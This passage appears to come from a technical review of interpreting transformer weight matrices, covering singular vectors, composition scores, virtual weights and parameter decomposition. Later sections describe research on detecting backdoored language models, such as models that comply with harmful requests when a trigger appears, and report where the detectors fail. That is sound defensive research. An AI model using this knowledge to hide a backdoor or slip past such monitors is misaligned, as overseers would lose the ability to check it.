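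The method works for OV products, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, but $W_{\text{out}}$ gave fewer clear lists than $W_{\text{in}}$. In automatic labelling across the GPT-2 family, this difference appeared mainly in GPT-2 medium, and nobody has explained it. It is therefore poor evidence that writing matrices are harder to interpret in general. The automatic labels, which came from GPT-3, are also noisy. They did not reproduce the pattern seen in a hand count of 960 directions of $W_{\text{in}}$, where the middle singular vectors had the clearest themes.

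Themes become rarer towards the early blocks, and most lists have none by about block 5. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), the main limitation of such projections is that they assume a layer uses the same directions as the output vocabulary. An early layer may use others, so a meaningless list from an early block is weak evidence that the direction is unimportant.

Singular vectors also have to be perpendicular, even when the model's features are not. Suppose $W_{\text{out}}$ writes two unit vectors $a$ and $b$ that are 60 degrees apart, with equal strength. Its left singular vectors point along $a + b$ and $a - b$, with singular values of 1.22 and 0.71. The token list for the first singular vector shows what the two features share, and the list for the second contrasts them, but neither shows $a$ or $b$ alone. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*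 (2026) starts from the weight vectors of single neurons instead. It searches for rotated versions of each vector whose token scores have high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far from the rest.

### Testing singular directions on a task

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) test whether singular directions affect the model's predictions. They decompose the QK and OV products, as well as $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, and multiply each singular direction by a mask between 0 and 1. They then train the masks to preserve the model's predictions on one task while switching off as many directions as possible. For most matrices, they replace the masked part with activations from a slightly altered prompt, so that later layers still receive realistic inputs.

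A small share of the singular directions was enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on tasks such as choosing the right name or pronoun. Attention heads that earlier work had treated as having one function combined several, along different directions. Changing the strength of single directions shifted predictions between "he" and "she". These results are better evidence than a token list, but they cover only the tasks the masks were trained on.

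Ahmad and colleagues also fold the biases into the matrices by adding a constant 1 to each input. The stream-side vectors of $W_{\text{in}}$ then gain an extra entry for the constant, which one has to drop before projecting them onto tokens. The stream-side vectors of $W_{\text{out}}$ keep their length, but a large output bias can dominate the first vector.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) splits the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into pairs of a detector, which responds to an input pattern, and an effector, which carries the output. It measures how much each pair contributes to a prediction and reports that this is orders of magnitude faster than training a separate interpretable model. For a single matrix, only one member of each pair is a direction in the residual stream. The effector of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the detector of $W_{\text{out}}$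 are patterns over neurons, and they cannot simply be joined because there is a nonlinearity between the two matrices.

### When singular vectors are unstable

If two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the weights can turn their vectors a long way. Take a matrix with singular values of 1.00 and 0.99 along the two axes, and add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}.$$

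For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with positive eigenvalues, an off-diagonal entry $\epsilon$ turns the singular vectors by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\epsilon}{\sigma_1 - \sigma_2}.$$

Here $\tan 2\theta = 0.02/0.01 = 2$, so the singular vectors turn by about 32 degrees. If the singular values were 1.5 and 1.0, the same change would turn the vectors by about 1 degree. If the singular values were exactly equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane would be valid singular vectors.

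This matters most for $W_O$, whose spectrum is close to that of a random matrix in several models. A random 1024 × 1024 matrix with entries of standard deviation 0.02 has singular values between 0 and 1.28, with an average gap of 0.00125. Randomly changing the entries by 5% would typically turn two neighbouring singular vectors by about 24 degrees, but it would turn the singular vector of a single outlier at 5 by less than 1 degree. The token list for an outlier in $W_Q$ is therefore much more trustworthy than the list for the tenth singular vector of a near-random $W_O$.

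The singular vectors of a single head's OV product are safer to interpret than those of the stacked $W_O$. In a model of this size, the product has 64 nonzero singular values. Even if both factors are random, neighbouring values differ on average by about 1.1% of their size, compared with 0.2% for the stacked $W_O$. Changing both factors by 5% then turns neighbouring vectors by about 8 degrees. The product also doesn't depend on how the head is split between $W_V$ and $W_O$. That split is arbitrary, and it can make all the singular values of the head's $W_O$ equal, which leaves its individual singular vectors undefined. When the heads are stacked, one singular vector can also mix directions from several unrelated heads.

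*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the top three singular vectors of each head's $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ as features. It labels each vector automatically from the texts in which the hidden state lies most strongly along it. For $W_Q$ and $W_K$, these are texts to which the matrix responds. For $W_O$, the stream contains the direction in these texts, but any layer may have written it, so the label may not describe what the head writes.

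A simple check is to add a little noise to the matrix, repeat the decomposition and keep only the lists that change little. If several singular values are close together but far from the rest, the subspace spanned by their vectors is stable even though the individual vectors are not. One can then interpret the subspace as a whole and compare it with others using principal angles.

### Composition scores between heads

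A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, its keys or its values. Elhage and colleagues measure each kind of connection with a composition score,

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\, \|W\|_F},$$

where $W$ is the OV product of the earlier head. $R$ is $W_K^\top W_Q$ of the later head for queries (Q-composition), $W_Q^\top W_K$ for keys (K-composition) and $W_O W_V$ for values (V-composition).

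Dividing by the two norms removes the overall scale of the reader and the writer and leaves the match between their directions. OV norms can rise with depth, as they do in GPT-2 small, which makes late writers look strongly connected even if they match their readers no better than early ones. If OV norms grow by 4.5% per block, then without the division a writer in block 28 scores 2.4 times as high as an equally well aligned writer in block 8.

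A late writer's longer output does, however, have more influence on a given reader, because the reader divides everything it receives by the same stream length. The normalised score shows whether two heads are aligned, and one can multiply it by each writer's norm to compare how strongly several writers affect the same reader.

*Transformer Connectomics* (2026) defines the connection between two heads as $\|RW\|_F$, without dividing by the norms, and adds the scores for queries, keys and values. The sum depends on the arbitrary scale that the embeddings and writing matrices share. Doubling that scale doubles the query and key scores but quadruples the value score, because $W_O$ appears in both the reader and the writer for values. Rescaling can therefore change the ranking of head pairs without changing the model's outputs.

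Software can also get the score wrong by reordering the matrices. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other preserves the trace but can change the Frobenius norm. For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

give $\|AB\|_F = 1$ but $\|BA\|_F = 0$. A mistake of this kind affected one diagram in the 2021 work of Elhage and colleagues. The corrected diagram shows more connections between heads than the original did.

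### The right random baseline

Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices with the same shapes. Wang instead keeps the singular values of the trained matrices and rotates one of the two at random, which makes the expected value of $C^2$ exactly $1/d$, whatever the singular values are. In GPT-2 small, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

The spread around that average does depend on the spectra. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's squared norm that belongs to its $k$-th singular value, and $q_k$ the same for the writer. Wang's formula for the variance is equivalent to

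$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_k q_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big).$$

Suppose a pair of heads in GPT-2 small has a score of 0.044, so that $C^2$ is 50% above chance. If both products have 64 equal singular values, the score is about 25 standard deviations above chance. If the squared shares sum to 0.25 for both products, as they do when four singular values dominate, the score is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance. Reading matrices tend to have more outliers than $W_O$, so a single threshold for $C$ would treat pairs with different spectra unequally.

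The score's maximum also depends on the matrices' singular values. Two products that each have 64 equal singular values and use the same subspace score $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, while a pair of rank-one matrices can reach 1.

Wang scored all pairs of heads in seven models. The table gives the percentage of pairs at least two standard deviations above chance, followed by the percentage at least two below.

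| Model | Keys | Queries | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Earlier heads tend to write along directions that later heads use for queries and keys, and to avoid those that later heads use for values. Among the reading matrices, $W_V$ thus again differs from $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Why heads avoid one another's value directions is an open question. In two Pythia models, the alignment with query and key directions appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and the avoidance of value directions developed later.

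Random rotations are the right baseline for testing whether trained heads align at all. But if half of all pairs are far above chance, being above chance does not make a pair unusual, since many heads may share a few common directions. To find unusual connections, Wang therefore compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers.

One ablation test strongly supported the map. The map grouped 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into a community that contained all five known induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated random text. Replacing only the five induction heads' outputs removed 60.8%, and replacing those of matched random sets of heads removed a median of 1.9%. The weight-based grouping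 therefore included heads involved in copying that a search for typical induction behaviour had missed.

A second application is less convincing. Wang used the map to find two stream directions whose removal destroyed 82% to 96% of this copying ability in six models. But removing them also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4 nats in the GPT-2 models and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the Pythia models. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so the Pythia models had lost most of their other abilities.

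A head can also pass information through only a few of its directions. The score for whole heads can miss such a narrow channel because it averages over all directions. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for connections in these low-dimensional subspaces in *Talking Heads*.

### Virtual weights and interference

Composition scores summarise the connection between two whole heads. One can also multiply a later reading matrix by an earlier writing matrix, such as $W_{\text{in}}$ of block 8 times $W_{\text{out}}$ of block 3. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of the product virtual weights. In this example, each entry is the inner product of the direction that a neuron in block 3 writes and the direction that a neuron in block 8 reads. The same calculation works for tokens and learned features.

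Some large virtual weights connect neurons whose activations are correlated. In GPT-2 small, Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons whose write and read directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, when none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of such pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

Others appear only because the stream has too few dimensions for all the features that pass through it. If 4,096 writing directions and 4,096 reading directions are placed at random in a stream of width 256, the typical cosine between a writing direction and a reading direction is about 0.06, but the largest of the 16.8 million is about 0.33. Training can reduce the most harmful overlaps, but it cannot make all the directions perpendicular.

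In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) demonstrate the problem in a trained transformer. Their model, built at Anthropic, has one block, a residual stream of width 256 and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse model that predicts the MLP's output using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. Multiplying out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave them about 331 million virtual weights.

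One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "IN" comes before the final "E". On the direct path from input to output, the largest virtual weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it has an effect. A faulty transcoder can't be the cause, because the direct path involves no learned features.

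To separate such interference from useful connections, Turner and colleagues measure how much each weight changes the output probabilities. If a weight changes the token scores by the vector $a$, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, its effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

averaged over the text. For a change $a$ in a single token's score, the variance is $a^2 p(1-p)$. Suppose one weight adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 0.5 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3. The first has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 and the second of 0.026, so the weight that is six times smaller has almost 6,000 times the effect.

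They also measure helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they remove a weight. Large virtual weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes harmful. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and this worked much better than removing the smallest weights.

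In another example, contributions from different paths cancel. One feature responds to newlines in code, and its largest positive virtual weights come from token positions. But position also affects the feature through attention, in nearly the opposite way, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant value. Looking only at the direct path would wrongly suggest that the feature depends on position.

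Besides interference, another obstacle is the number of weights that may be useful. In a sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48% had a positive average helpfulness, so tens of millions of weights in this tiny model may be of some use. Turner and colleagues think that choosing better features is more likely to make the model readable than improving how weights are filtered.

Their model has no normalisation layers, so its virtual weights have a fixed scale. In an ordinary transformer, the effect of a virtual weight also depends on the size of the residual stream at each token. The norms of writing weights rise with depth, which makes virtual weights from late layers larger. The largest virtual weights may therefore come mostly from late layers, so it is better to rank virtual weights separately for each reader.

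### Parameter decomposition

Singular vectors divide a matrix according to its geometry. Parameter decomposition divides it according to which parts the model needs for its predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the AI company Goodfire, writes each matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent of rank one and $\Delta$ is a small remainder. The vectors need not be perpendicular, and there may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. The method can therefore separate overlapping features that a singular value decomposition would mix.

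For every token, a second network estimates each subcomponent's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours decompositions that need few subcomponents per token. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are shrunk by any amount, including amounts optimised to change the output as much as possible.

The researchers decomposed a four-block model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which the average token needed 205. In the attention layer of the second block, the numbers in use were:

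| Matrix | Subcomponents in use |
|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | 15 |
| $W_K$ | 48 |
| $W_V$ | 226 |
| $W_O$ | 97 |

These counts come from a single layer, but they again separate $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from $W_V$ and $W_O$. They also show that a matrix's spectrum can be a poor guide to how many directions it uses. A random 768 × 768 matrix has an effective rank of about 620, so a near-random spectrum would suggest that $W_O$ uses hundreds of directions, but the decomposition accounts for its effect on the output with only 97.

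The subcomponents also span multiple heads. One subcomponent of $W_Q$ and one of $W_K$ produce much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads of that layer. Removing the $W_Q$ subcomponent sharply reduces this attention. OV and QK products are the most reliable matrices from which to compute singular vectors, but analyzing one head at a time can miss a function that several heads share.

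A subcomponent can respond strongly to an input without affecting the prediction. One subcomponent of $W_Q$ responds to most forms of verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the prediction only when a word like "it" or "there" comes earlier. It needs a matching key, and $W_Q$ alone does not show which keys match.

The decomposition is still far from a complete account of the model. With all subcomponents active, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the important ones raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training. When an optimiser searched for harmful combinations, the divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps and 25.3 with 160.

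Explanations that use few subcomponents are especially easy to disrupt. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents alone raised this to 0.895, but harmful combinations of the others reduced it to less than 0.0005. With a set of 150 subcomponents, the probability under such combinations was 0.443. A small set that reproduces a prediction may therefore contain only a small portion of the subcomponents that produce it.

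### Adding real activations to the weights

The main argument for using weights alone is that they cover every input, including rare ones that a text sample would miss. The method also needs little compute. Wang's full map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which applies singular value decomposition to the image-text model CLIP, adds that sparse autoencoders, a common way to learn features from activations, can yield entirely different features when trained on similar data. Analyzing the weights of a finished model avoids this problem.

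The argument for adding activations is that weights show how a matrix would transform an input, but not which inputs occur. Suppose a reading matrix has singular values of 2 and 1, and the stream's standard deviation is 0.1 along the first corresponding input direction and 3 along the second. The outputs have standard deviations of 0.2 and 3, so the second direction dominates the output despite its smaller singular value. The interference experiments show that this gap between weights and behaviour also occurs in trained models.

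One compromise is to weight each matrix by the activations it receives. Let $z$ be the averaged value vector that enters a head's $W_O$, and let $C_z = \mathbb{E}[z z^\top]$ over a sample of text. The matrix

$$W_O\, C_z\, W_O^\top$$

then describes what the head actually writes, and its top eigenvectors are the stream directions along which it writes most.

This weighting makes the result for $W_O$ independent of how the OV product is split between $W_O$ and $W_V$, but it does not do the same for $W_V$. Changing the split to $G W_V$ and $W_O G^{-1}$ also turns $z$ into $Gz$ and $C_z$ into $G C_z G^\top$, so the factors of $G$ cancel in the result for $W_O$. The corresponding matrix for $W_V$ is $C_x^{1/2} W_V^\top W_V C_x^{1/2}$, where $C_x$ is the same average for the normalised stream. This matrix still changes with $G$, so one should use the full OV product in place of $W_V$.

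When the ranking uses activations, the text sample determines which directions look important, and a direction that matters only for rare inputs drops to the bottom. It is therefore useful to compute the ranking both with and without activations. A direction that is strong in the weights but hardly active in the sample may be interference, or it may serve inputs that the sample lacks. Searching a larger text collection for the inputs that activate the direction most, and then removing it on those inputs, can help distinguish these cases.

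## Choosing matrices to compare, edit or fine-tune

Someone with a base model and a fine-tuned version of it may want to find out what the fine-tuning added, suppress part of that by editing the weights, or train another behaviour with little compute. Each task involves choosing which matrices to work on, and those that suit one task can be a poor choice for another.

### Comparing two checkpoints

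Subtracting a matrix's base weights from its fine-tuned weights gives the weight difference $\Delta W$. If its singular values are $\sigma_k$ and its singular vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$, then for an input $a$ the fine-tuned matrix adds

$$\Delta W\, a = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot a)\, u_k$$

to what the base matrix would have produced. For a writing matrix, $v_k$ is a pattern of neuron activations or head outputs, and $u_k$ is the stream direction that the layer now adds when this pattern occurs.

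The first few singular vectors of a weight difference can capture a narrow behaviour because gradients are sums of outer products. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that training a matrix repeatedly on a single input with plain gradient descent produces a weight difference that has rank one and responds only to that input. Fine-tuning data contain many inputs, but the updates from examples that share an unusual prompt and an unusual response should still add up to a large singular value.

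Zhong and Raghunathan's method and the main weight comparison in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) use only $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. These matrices write to the residual stream, so one can compare their output directions with the stream's activations or decode them into tokens. For a reading matrix, one can do this only with the input directions, which show what the layer responds to after fine-tuning, not what it does in response.

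### Monitoring inputs

Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the smallest and largest cosine between the residual stream and each direction. They then flag any input whose cosine with any direction falls outside its recorded range.

Among $n$ conversations of the same kind, the newest is equally likely to hold any rank along each direction, so it sets a new maximum with probability $1/n$ and a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 40 directions in each of 29 layers and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4.6%. The measured rates on backdoored models were below 1%, probably in part because one odd conversation often falls outside the range for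 several directions at once.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Zhong and Raghunathan tested versions of Llama 2 7B with backdoors that make the model comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine settings, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered responses on average. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, it flagged 67% of responses and only 27% of prompts before the response began. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the trigger words were too common in the ordinary conversations. After retraining with rarer words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts but still only 70% of responses, so common words explain at most part of the failure.

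The monitor also flagged questions on subjects that models had been trained to forget. It caught 91% and 95% of them in two models but only 36% in a third, Zephyr-RMU. Removing the singular vector directions from Zephyr-RMU's residual stream whenever they triggered an alarm still restored 77% of the biology score that the model had lost, although this required a looser threshold with 8.5% false alarms. Singular vectors can therefore capture a change that affects the model's behavior even when the detection rate is low.

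Zhong and Raghunathan examined the public chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, a language model summarised the conversations with the most extreme cosines. For Qwen, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo had fewer emoji summaries than Llama but used emoji more often, so the number of directions is a poor measure of how strong a behaviour is. This kind of audit also cannot reveal behaviours absent from the sampled conversations.

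The method needs the base weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned matrices themselves, detection was perfect for some models and near chance for others. A likely reason is that the top singular vectors of a full matrix mostly reflect pretraining.

### Decoding the difference into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded the directions instead, which requires no conversations containing the trigger. They built backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B that repeat a hostile sentence, bring up whales, comply with harmful requests or disparage a public figure. They took four left singular vectors from each writing matrix, decoded each with both signs and combined the token lists across layers 8 to 31. They then checked how high the words naming the hidden behaviour ranked among about 72,600 tokens.

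Projecting the vectors straight onto the vocabulary put such a word among the first ten in only 2 of 12 settings. The result improved greatly when they allowed for what later layers do to a direction. The scores are then

$$W_U\, \mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell\, u_k),$$

where $J_\ell$ estimates how a small change to the stream after layer $\ell$ alters the final stream, averaged over ordinary text. With a refined estimate called the J++-lens, a target word ranked among the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. A poor token list for a middle layer can therefore be a fault of the decoding and not of the direction.

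For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most of the backdoors, the target words ranked low in the control. For harmful compliance trained with LoRA, however, refusal words ranked second in the control and first in the backdoored model. This control showed that the comparison had detected a change in how the model refuses, which fine-tuning caused in both models, rather than a trigger that switches refusal off.

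These tests were also favourable, because 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) used much smaller shares. They trained adapters for Llama-3.2-3B to output a fixed word after a trigger, then projected the first singular direction of the $W_O$ update onto the vocabulary. They recorded the word's rank among the top 20 tokens, or 21 if it was absent. Its average rank was 4.8 with 5% of the data poisoned but 20.4 with 1%, so at 1% the word was almost always missing from the top 20. Using more directions or a better lens might help, but nobody seems to have tested the J++-lens on such small shares.

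### What writing matrices leave out

For an MLP, let $m_0$ be the neuron activations in the base model and $m_1$ those in the fine-tuned model. Ignoring biases, the layer's output changes by

$$(W_{\text{out}} + \Delta W_{\text{out}})\, m_1 - W_{\text{out}}\, m_0 = \Delta W_{\text{out}}\, m_1 + W_{\text{out}}\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

A comparison of writing matrices covers only the first term. The second term comes from changes to $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{gate}}$ and from changes in earlier layers. Suppose a neuron in the base model has an output vector of length 0.5 pointing towards whale words. If fine-tuning changes $W_{\text{in}}$ so that the neuron's activation on a certain prompt rises from 0 to 4, the neuron adds a vector of length 2 towards those words, even though $\Delta W_{\text{out}}$ is zero.

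Petrowitsch and colleagues confirmed this limitation with a model in which only the reading matrices had changed. The behaviour worked as well as before, but they could no longer detect it by comparing writing matrices. They could still detect it by comparing the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text. In other cases those comparisons failed and comparing weights worked, so both methods are worth using.

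The input side of the reading matrices provides different information. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the top right singular vectors of the differences in all early-layer reading matrices, then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly its stream vector aligned with one of these directions, relative to other tokens. The comparison matters because updates to reading matrices tend to align with the main activation directions, which many tokens share.

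A trigger word ranked first or second in four of six models. In the other two, the top tokens were words from the hidden behaviour, "hate" and "whale". These words appeared in every triggered answer, and the reading matrices process answers as well as prompts during training.

In the four models where the search succeeded, the control also ranked the trigger among its top three tokens. This is expected because updates to reading matrices follow the activations, and both models were trained on the same prompts. A high rank therefore means that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a token. Testing whether the token switches on a hidden behaviour requires adding it to ordinary prompts and checking the answers.

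Detectors that use no decoding also benefit from the reading matrices. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated five numbers for the updates to each of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in one layer:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of singular values
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the update's entries

A logistic regression on these 20 numbers classified all 100 unseen adapters correctly for each of three model families. The fitted detector relied most on $W_V$ in Qwen, on $W_Q$ and $W_V$ in Gemma, and on $W_Q$, $W_O$ and $W_K$ in Llama. Regression coefficients are only a rough guide to importance when the inputs are correlated, but these don't support keeping only $W_O$.

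No single statistic works everywhere either. The norm was one of the two weakest indicators in this study, but in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norm statistics of the updates perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. The norm of an update also depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so a threshold from one collection of adapters may fail on another. Both detectors need labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters, whereas singular vectors can be interpreted without them.

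All these comparisons of full checkpoints assume that neuron 5 in one model corresponds to neuron 5 in the other. Reordering a layer's neurons leaves its function unchanged but makes the weight difference large in almost every direction. A difference nearly as large as the weights may mean that the two checkpoints' neurons are not aligned.

### Editing the writing matrices

To suppress a group of words, Ruscio and Thompson use a direction $u$ computed from the unembedding alone. They scale each target word's row of $W_U$ to length one, take a weighted average of the rows and scale the result to length one. Then they edit $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ in every layer:

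$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u\, (u^\top W).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each matrix writes half as much along $u$ as before, and its output in perpendicular directions stays the same. For $u = (1, 0)$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{becomes} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Ruscio and Thompson tested the edit on text about capitals, continents and chemical elements. The log-probability of the target words fell by 3.0 and 3.4 nats in two base Llama models, making the words about 20 and 31 times less likely. In six of eight aligned models, it fell by 1.9 to 2.8 nats. Random directions with the same $\alpha$ changed it by at most 0.02 nats on average. Perplexity on unrelated text rose by no more than 11%.

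The effect was weak in two aligned models. In the SFT version of Mistral-7B, the fall was 0.92 nats. The method needs single-token words, and this model's tokenizer represents only 19 of the 32 test words that way. Edits aimed at one such word at a time lowered its log-probability by 1.5 to 5.4 nats, so limited coverage probably explains much of the weakness. In the DPO version of OLMo-2-7B, the fall was 0.03 nats despite full coverage, and Ruscio and Thompson have no explanation. The SFT version of the same model responded normally, with a fall of 2.65 nats, which suggests that the cause lies in the later DPO stage. Ruscio and Thompson also list effects near zero for the DPO and ORPO versions of Mistral-7B, which are not among the eight models in the main comparison, so the edit fails more often than that comparison suggests.

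Edits with the same $\alpha$ can differ in size, because the norm of an edit is $\alpha\|u^\top W\|$. In the example, the edit along $(1, 0)$ has norm $0.5 \times \sqrt{8} \approx 1.41$. An edit along $(0, 1)$ with the same $\alpha$ has norm $0.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and would need $\alpha = 1$ to match. Ruscio and Thompson therefore repeated the test on four versions of Pythia-410M, with random edits of the same norm in every matrix. They also split $u$ into the parts inside and outside the prediction subspace, and scaled each part to length one.

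| Direction removed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Change in target log-probability (nats) | Rise in perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction $u$ | −3.8 to −4.1 | 31% to 65% |
| Part inside the prediction subspace | −3.0 to −3.6 | 93% to 203% |
| Part outside the prediction subspace | −1.3 to −1.5 | close to 0% |
| Random, same norm | −0.02 to −0.03 | 0% to 1% |

The size of the edit therefore cannot explain its effect on the target words. The full edit badly damages this small model, however. Halving $\alpha$ reduces the rise in perplexity to between 7% and 17% and still lowers the target log-probability by 1.6 to 1.7 nats. The part of the edit outside the prediction subspace works better, with nearly the same effect and almost no damage. This is probably because directions inside the prediction subspace affect the scores of many words at once, so removing them harms unrelated predictions.

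A successful edit reduces what every layer can write towards the target words, whichever matrices worked out that those words were the answer, so its success doesn't identify where that knowledge is stored. Ruscio and Thompson also compared a writing edit with a reading edit, which makes $W_Q$ and $W_K$ respond half as strongly to $u$. They applied each at the same layer, two thirds of the way through the network. The reading edit changed the attention scores in later layers 0.93 to 0.97 times as much as the writing edit did. They did not match the edits' norms, but the result gives no sign that changes to one group of matrices spread much further than changes to the other.

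### Fine-tuning one group of matrices

Updates to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ during alignment favour the main activation directions far more than updates to other matrices do. To test whether adapters therefore belong on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, Ruscio and Thompson placed LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time.

A fair comparison of adapters requires equal numbers of trainable parameters, not equal ranks. An adapter of rank $r$ on an $m \times n$ matrix has $r(m + n)$ parameters. In a layer of GPT-2 small, for example, adapters on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have $3{,}072\,r$ parameters in total, while adapters on $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ have $5{,}376\,r$. Rank 28 on the first pair and rank 16 on the second therefore both give 86,016 parameters per layer.

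Ruscio and Thompson chose the ranks in this way and used the same SFT recipe for every placement, with two seeds.

| Matrices with adapters | Fall in held-out SFT loss (nats) | Change in WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$ | 0.205 | +0.4% to +0.5% |
| $W_O$, $W_{\text{out}}$ | 0.244 | −0.3% |
| $W_V$, $W_{\text{in}}$ | 0.250 | −0.5% to −0.6% |
| All six | 0.248 | −0.5% |

Adapters on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ alone achieve 83% of the improvement from adapters on all six matrices. The other two groups do about as well as all six together. With two seeds, the differences between 0.244, 0.248 and 0.250 are too small to rank these placements. The disadvantage of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ is larger, plausibly because these matrices can change which tokens a head attends to, but not what the head copies from them or what the MLP computes from a given input.

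If adapters can go on only one group of matrices, the results favour either $W_V$ and $W_{\text{in}}$ or the writing matrices for a similar task. The experiment measured only SFT loss, so it does not show whether these placements would be equally good for learning new facts, preference training or preserving a safety behaviour.

### Claims that one group stores a behaviour

The adapter results show that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the least effective place for an adapter, even though they have the most distinctive updates in ordinary alignment. The weight difference shows where changes occurred when every matrix could be trained, but finding which matrices can produce the change on their own requires training one group at a time.

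A large or well-oriented update in one group of matrices is therefore weak evidence that the group stores a behaviour. A successful adapter does not establish this either, because several groups can learn the same task. Petrowitsch and colleagues' whale behaviour worked whether all the matrices had changed or only the reading matrices.

Swapping weights between two checkpoints gives a more direct test. One can reset a single group of matrices in the fine-tuned model to its base weights and measure how much of the behaviour remains, then add only that group's update to the base model and see whether the behaviour appears. For example, if a behaviour occurs on 90% of prompts after fine-tuning and resetting $W_O$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ lowers this to 10%, the behaviour depends on their updates. But if adding those updates to the base model produces it on only 5% of prompts, it also depends on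 changes to other weights, so the writing matrices don't store it by themselves. If resetting a group removes the behaviour and adding its update produces it, the claim that the group stores the behaviour is well supported for that checkpoint, though another training run could put the same behaviour in different matrices.
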